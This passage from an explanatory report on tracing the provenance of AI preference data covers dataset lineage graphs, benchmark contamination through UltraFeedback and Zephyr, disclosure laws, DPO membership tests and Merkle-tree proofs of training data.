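Tracing the 83 datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. Chains are longest in mathematics, with an average depth of 2.92 links compared with 1.05 for general data. This is because dataset makers keep rewriting and extending the same few collections of problems. The MATH dataset, one of these collections, is a direct source for 19 other datasets.

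When a dataset draws on the same source by two routes, it can contain the same examples twice. In 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1% of the content was redundant in this way. The highest share was 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1, which includes the Self-Instruct dataset both directly and through Alpaca.

Test questions spread along the same routes. Li and colleagues found questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 questions (37.95%) in the Omni-MATH benchmark, although its makers never added the benchmark directly. The questions came from two of the dataset's sources, which contain 79% and 58% of Omni-MATH. UltraFeedback, which is in the graph but wasn't one of the 83 starting points, contains 811 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions.

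The agents found the routes, and a separate comparison of the texts produced the percentages. A route shows only that test questions could have reached a dataset, since the dataset's maker may have taken part of a source and left those questions out. The comparison counted only exact matches, so it would miss reworded test questions.

Li and colleagues argue that links based on documentation hold up better than text comparison because they survive even when a later team rewrites every question. But the paper acknowledges that the system can't find a source that nobody documented. If a description says only that a dataset is "based on" another, the agent guesses how the makers used it or records a direct copy by default. The paper gives no error rate for the finished links, and some of its dates look wrong. For example, it dates FineWeb, a web collection that Hugging Face released in 2024,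 to September 2021. Because the system deletes any link whose source is dated later than the dataset built from it, a wrong date can remove a real link or let a false one through.

*OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier project from the same laboratory, offers a partial check. It mainly ranks datasets by training the same base models on each and testing the results, but it also includes a lineage tool that works in nearly the same way as the later project's. Starting from 70 leading datasets, the tool found 411 datasets and 941 links. Both projects' graphs have about 2.3 links per dataset, which is reassuring but not independent confirmation.

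However, the two projects report very different depths. In *OpenDataArena*, chains average 5.18 links for mathematics and 4.83 for general data. The depths probably differ because *OpenDataArena* averages over the leading datasets it started from, while *Tracing the Roots* averages over all the datasets in its graph, including those with no known source.

### Adding models to the graph

Models often write the answers in preference data, judge them or filter the pairs, so a graph of datasets alone leaves out much of the data's history. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) includes both models and datasets. Its system, ModSleuth, separates direct dependencies, which affect a model's training, from indirect ones, such as a test that influenced the developers' decisions.

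ModSleuth was applied to four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, SmolLM3 and a research model called DR Tulu. It recovered 1,060 links that a second model could verify from the cited documents, while the best general-purpose system, working from a single prompt, found 314. In a wider count of 1,654 verified links, 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and only 28 involved one model inheriting another's weights. A family tree of models that shows only inherited weights would therefore miss most of these links.

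Some links were visible only in code. The Olmo 3 paper describes its DPO data in general terms, but a training script for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model lists the data files, whose names show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o helped produce some of the pairs. The team had to combine three documents to establish that Nemotron 3 Super's reward model started from a Qwen model and was trained on HelpSteer3 and Arena votes.

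Identifying what a name referred to was harder than finding the name. "Olmo 3 32B" can refer to several versions of a model, and a paper may not specify which. ModSleuth therefore records only what the evidence supports, for example the model family and size but not the exact version. Adhikesaven and colleagues call their graph a lower bound because it contains only links that developers declared. They also note that Claude models both extracted and verified the links, so the two steps could share errors.

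*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 links. A second person rechecked the type of 285 links and nearly always agreed (kappa 0.88). But the total for a model depends heavily on the method. *Model Maps* recorded 782 links for SmolLM3, while ModSleuth verified 127. The two teams used different documents and rules about what counts as a link, so neither number is the true size of SmolLM3's ancestry.

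An easier method is to follow the tags that uploaders add on Hugging Face. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) started from 3,988 language models and followed their tags until no new links appeared, but found only 708 datasets. In the February 2026 audit described earlier, Jewitt and colleagues found that 29.6% of models on Hugging Face name the model they started from, about four times the share that name a training dataset. Tags are therefore more useful for tracing weights than preference pairs.

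### Is there a graph of preference data alone?

No published lineage graph appears to cover preference data alone. *Tracing the Roots* includes no preference datasets among its 83 starting points, and *OpenDataArena* selects datasets meant for imitation training. The closest work is Djuhera and colleagues' comparison of five preference datasets. They published a task category, a difficulty rating and reward scores for the pairs, which describe the pairs' content but not their origin.

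Existing graphs would also need new kinds of link. Li and colleagues distinguish five ways of making one dataset from another: rewriting questions, writing new reasoning for existing questions, generating new examples from old ones, combining sources, and copying. None of these covers judging which answer is better. Hong and colleagues' 13 categories are more suitable because they include separate ones for models that write data, models that annotate it, and models whose answers or ratings are used for preference training. In a graph of preference data, each pair would need separate links for its prompt, its two answers and its label.

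### Tracing Zephyr's preferences back

*Zephyr* (2023) prints two answers from its model to a user who asks to be roasted. Before preference training, the model joked about the user's taste in music and burnt chicken. Afterwards, it offered constructive criticism and advice on communication skills. An auditor might want to trace the preference data to find out which judgments led the model to be polite when the user had asked for insults.

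The table follows the preference data of a model like Zephyr back to its origins.

| Link | Record needed | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| From the model to the binarized dataset | Name and exact version of the file | The name, yes; an auditor may have to infer the version from dates |
| From the binarized dataset to UltraFeedback | The rule for choosing each pair, and the version of the original | The rule, yes; individual pairs by matching their text |
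| From UltraFeedback to its prompt sources | The source, author and date of each prompt | The six sources, yes; most authors and dates, no |
| From the answers to the 17 models | The model, its version and the instructions it received | Names, yes; versions mainly for the open models |
| From the scores to GPT-4 | The version, date and guidelines | Guidelines, yes; version and date, no |
| From GPT-4 to its own training | OpenAI's preference data and guidelines | Not public |

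UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, which allow six comparisons, and Cui and colleagues trained their own reward model on 340,025 comparisons from it. Zephyr's developers binarized the dataset by keeping one pair of answers per prompt and dropping the other two. An auditor with only the binarized copy can't tell whether GPT-4 gave either dropped answer nearly the same score as the chosen one.

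UltraFeedback's paper names the six collections that supplied its prompts, but some of those collections drew on earlier ones. A ShareGPT prompt can be traced only as far as an anonymous ChatGPT user.

Cui and colleagues also removed 48 prompts that shared a run of 13 words with a test question, but they checked only three test sets and advised users to check any others they planned to use. TruthfulQA wasn't among the three, although the paper lists it as a source of prompts. The information needed to prevent Zephyr's contaminated test score was therefore public from the start, but people could download the binarized file without opening the paper.

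Ten of the 17 models that wrote the answers belong to the Llama family. Some models were trained on datasets that also supplied prompts: UltraLM on UltraChat, WizardLM on Evol-Instruct and Vicuna on ShareGPT. These models may therefore have answered questions from their own training data. Several open models have a version number in their names, such as WizardLM-13B-v1.2. The names of the three commercial models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard, don't identify a fixed version, and their owners updated the models during 2023.

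A provenance record would need to link GPT-4 to the dataset in three roles, because it answered requests, scored answers and wrote most of the principles that Cui and colleagues put in front of requests. They published the scoring guidelines but describe the judge only as GPT-4. If OpenAI changed the model during the project, some scores could reflect a different standard from others, and nobody could now tell which.

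Despite the gaps, the auditor could investigate why Zephyr's answer changed by searching UltraFeedback for requests for insults or jokes. The dataset includes GPT-4's reasons for its scores, so the auditor could read why it preferred one answer to another. If GPT-4 usually preferred the polite answers, those pairs would be a plausible cause of the change. To test this, the auditor would have to remove them, retrain the model and repeat the request, because a lineage graph can only narrow the search for a cause.

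### A minimum record for an alignment audit

The gaps in the Zephyr example suggest what an auditor would need as a minimum.

| Record | What it lets an auditor find out |
|---|---|
| A fixed identifier and version for every dataset and model | Whether the developer used the file with a known error or the corrected one |
| A content hash for each prompt, answer and label | Whether the same item appears elsewhere, and whether anyone has changed it |
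| The type of derivation for each link | Whether a team copied, rewrote, generated, filtered, judged or binarized the data |
| The origin and date of each label | Whether a person or a model made the judgment, which one, and how long ago |
| The version of the guidelines | What "better" meant when the annotator decided |
| The datasets used by each model and reward model | Which old judgments reached the model indirectly |

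A content hash is like the checksums described earlier, but it covers a single item instead of a whole file. With a common 32-byte hash, hashing each of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts would add about 2 megabytes, less than the size of many photographs.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* to trace more than 99% of 1.45 million items to 20 original sources. The items were problems with checkable answers, which developers use for reinforcement learning. They calculated a hash for each problem and went through the datasets in order of release to see where it first appeared. For problems with no exact match, they used a model to find others with a similar meaning and checked the matches by hand.

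The same method would suit prompts in preference datasets, because developers often reuse them unchanged. But the text must be cleaned before hashing, since a single extra space produces a completely different code. Huang and colleagues had to inspect 30 to 50 examples from every dataset to find and remove added instructions. Matching hashes can show that two datasets share a prompt, but not who judged the answers or under what guidelines, because that information isn't in the text.

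The dates, the guidelines and the annotator's identity are the most urgent details to record. A later team can calculate hashes for an old file, but it can't reconstruct which version of GPT-4 scored an answer in 2023. Version 1.1 of the Croissant format already has room for much of this information, so the main problem is getting people to fill it in while they still know the answers. Hashing the labels on delivery would also help reveal whether anyone tampered with them before training.

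A partial record is still useful. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA reasoning model, describes a reward model trained on about 82,000 pairs. Roughly 50,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which anyone can download and inspect. NVIDIA produced the other 32,000 or so, partly by having a stronger model write bad answers and pairing them with good answers from a weaker one. The report explains how NVIDIA made these pairs, but outsiders can't inspect them.

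### What the law requires from closed models

Developers of closed models disclose much less. Hong and colleagues' map of Olmo 3 contains 681 datasets, models, tests and other items, while their map of Claude 4 contains 56. Of those 56, 23 are tests Anthropic used to evaluate the model, so the map contains little about training data. The Claude 4 map is probably smaller because Anthropic published less, not because the model has a simpler history.

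Two disclosure laws apply to both closed and open models. One, California's AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, when the data was collected, whether the developer cleaned or modified it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it should cover preference data.

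Hong and colleagues object that developers must say whether they used synthetic data or filtering, but not which models or datasets were involved or how they evaluated them. They warn that such loose requirements can lead to uninformative disclosures. For example, a developer who had trained on UltraFeedback could perhaps comply by mentioning publicly available conversations with AI-generated ratings, a description too vague to identify the dataset or its version.

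The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. The template covers all stages of training, including alignment. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, so some of these models may still have no summary in late 2026.

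Under the template, providers name the large public datasets they used, those that make up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for the same type of content, such as text. They can describe smaller ones in general terms. That threshold excludes practically every preference dataset. UltraFeedback's 255,864 answers average 305 tokens, or about 78 million tokens in total. If a developer used public text datasets containing one trillion tokens, the threshold would be 30 billion, nearly 400 times the size of UltraFeedback. The rule makes sense for copyright, where quantity matters, but is poorly suited to alignment, where a small dataset can strongly affect a model's behavior.

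The template's section on synthetic data is more promising, because providers are asked to name models that generated training data. That could reveal which model wrote the answers in a preference dataset, but it is less clear whether the section covers a model that only scored them.

Neither law requires hashes, annotation guidelines, dates for individual labels or the history of a reward model. Hong and colleagues want disclosure rules to cover upstream models and datasets, and they expect companies to object that this information is a trade secret. That objection is partly reasonable for preference data, since companies regard their human labels as a competitive advantage. It is weaker for public datasets, because naming the version of UltraFeedback used in training wouldn't give competitors any data they couldn't already download. Companies could also show confidential records to an auditor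 and publish only the auditor's findings.

### What membership tests can show

If a developer discloses nothing, an outsider can try to infer the training data from the model's behavior. A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by measuring how likely the model is to produce it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts they were trained on than to similar texts they weren't.

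For a model trained with DPO, a tester can use both answers in a pair. Using the symbols from the DPO loss, the margin for a pair is

m = log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

Training usually increases the margin more on the pairs in the dataset than on similar pairs that the model hasn't seen. The tester therefore compares the average margin on the suspected pairs with the average on comparable pairs that can't have been in the training data.

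Suppose the averages are 3.0 for 1,000 suspected pairs and 2.0 for 1,000 comparison pairs, and that individual margins have a standard deviation of 8. The standard error of the difference is

8 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.36

The difference of 1.0 is about 2.8 standard errors, which would be unlikely by chance. For a single pair, the same difference would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Such a test can therefore provide evidence about a whole dataset, but little evidence about one person's label.

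The weak point of the test is its comparison pairs, which must resemble the suspected pairs in subject, style and age. Otherwise, the test may detect those differences instead of membership in the training data. For UltraFeedback, a tester would need new answers from the same 17 models and scores from the same version of GPT-4, and some of those models are no longer available. The tester also needs the reference model and the probability of any chosen text, which companies selling access to closed models often don't provide.

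Labels might help distinguish between versions of a dataset. For example, Argilla's version of UltraFeedback often has a different chosen answer from Zephyr's. A tester could find pairs of answers that the two versions rank in opposite orders and check which answer the model favors. In principle, this could show which version the developer used, although a model might favor an answer simply because it is better.

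A negative result is much harder to interpret. If old preference pairs reached the policy only through a reward model, the policy never trained on their text, so a membership test on the policy could easily find nothing. Adhikesaven and colleagues make a similar point about models that filter data or judge answers, which leave little or no trace in the final model's weights. Outsiders depend on the developer's records to trace such links.

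### What cryptographic proofs can show

Cryptography can make those records harder to falsify. Before training, a developer can calculate a hash for every preference pair, then combine the hashes two at a time until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing any label would change the final hash, so that hash commits the developer to the whole dataset without revealing any of it.

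If an auditor later asks about a particular pair, the developer can show that it was in the committed dataset by revealing the pair and one hash from each level of the tree. The auditor doesn't need to see the other pairs. The tree for a dataset of 63,967 pairs has 16 levels, so the proof needs 16 hashes, or 512 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The commitment doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset. To prove that, the developer also has to save copies of the model during training and record the order of the data and the random settings. An auditor can then start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next copy.

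Suppose training consists of 100 stretches, and the developer used undisclosed data in five of them. An auditor who repeats 20 random stretches has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. Repeating a fifth of a large model's pretraining would be extremely expensive, but preference training with DPO is usually a small part of the total, so an auditor might be able to repeat all of it. The results won't match exactly because computers round slightly differently, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept.

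This check would require the developer to give the auditor access to the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids that by showing that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. But producing one takes far more computation than the training itself, so the method is difficult to use for large models.

The auditor must also confirm that the checked model is the one customers use, because a developer could add another round of training after the check. The developer could publish a hash of the final weights and let the auditor compare it with a hash of the weights running on its servers.

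Even a complete proof of what a model was trained on can't establish that the original record is true. If a labeling company's workers secretly asked a chatbot to choose the better answer, the developer could prove that it had trained on exactly those labels and still be wrong to call them human. The labeling company could digitally sign each batch, along with its date and guideline version, so that the developer couldn't change any of these later without detection. To find out who made the judgments, an auditor would still have to visit the labeling company or have other people judge a sample of the pairs again.
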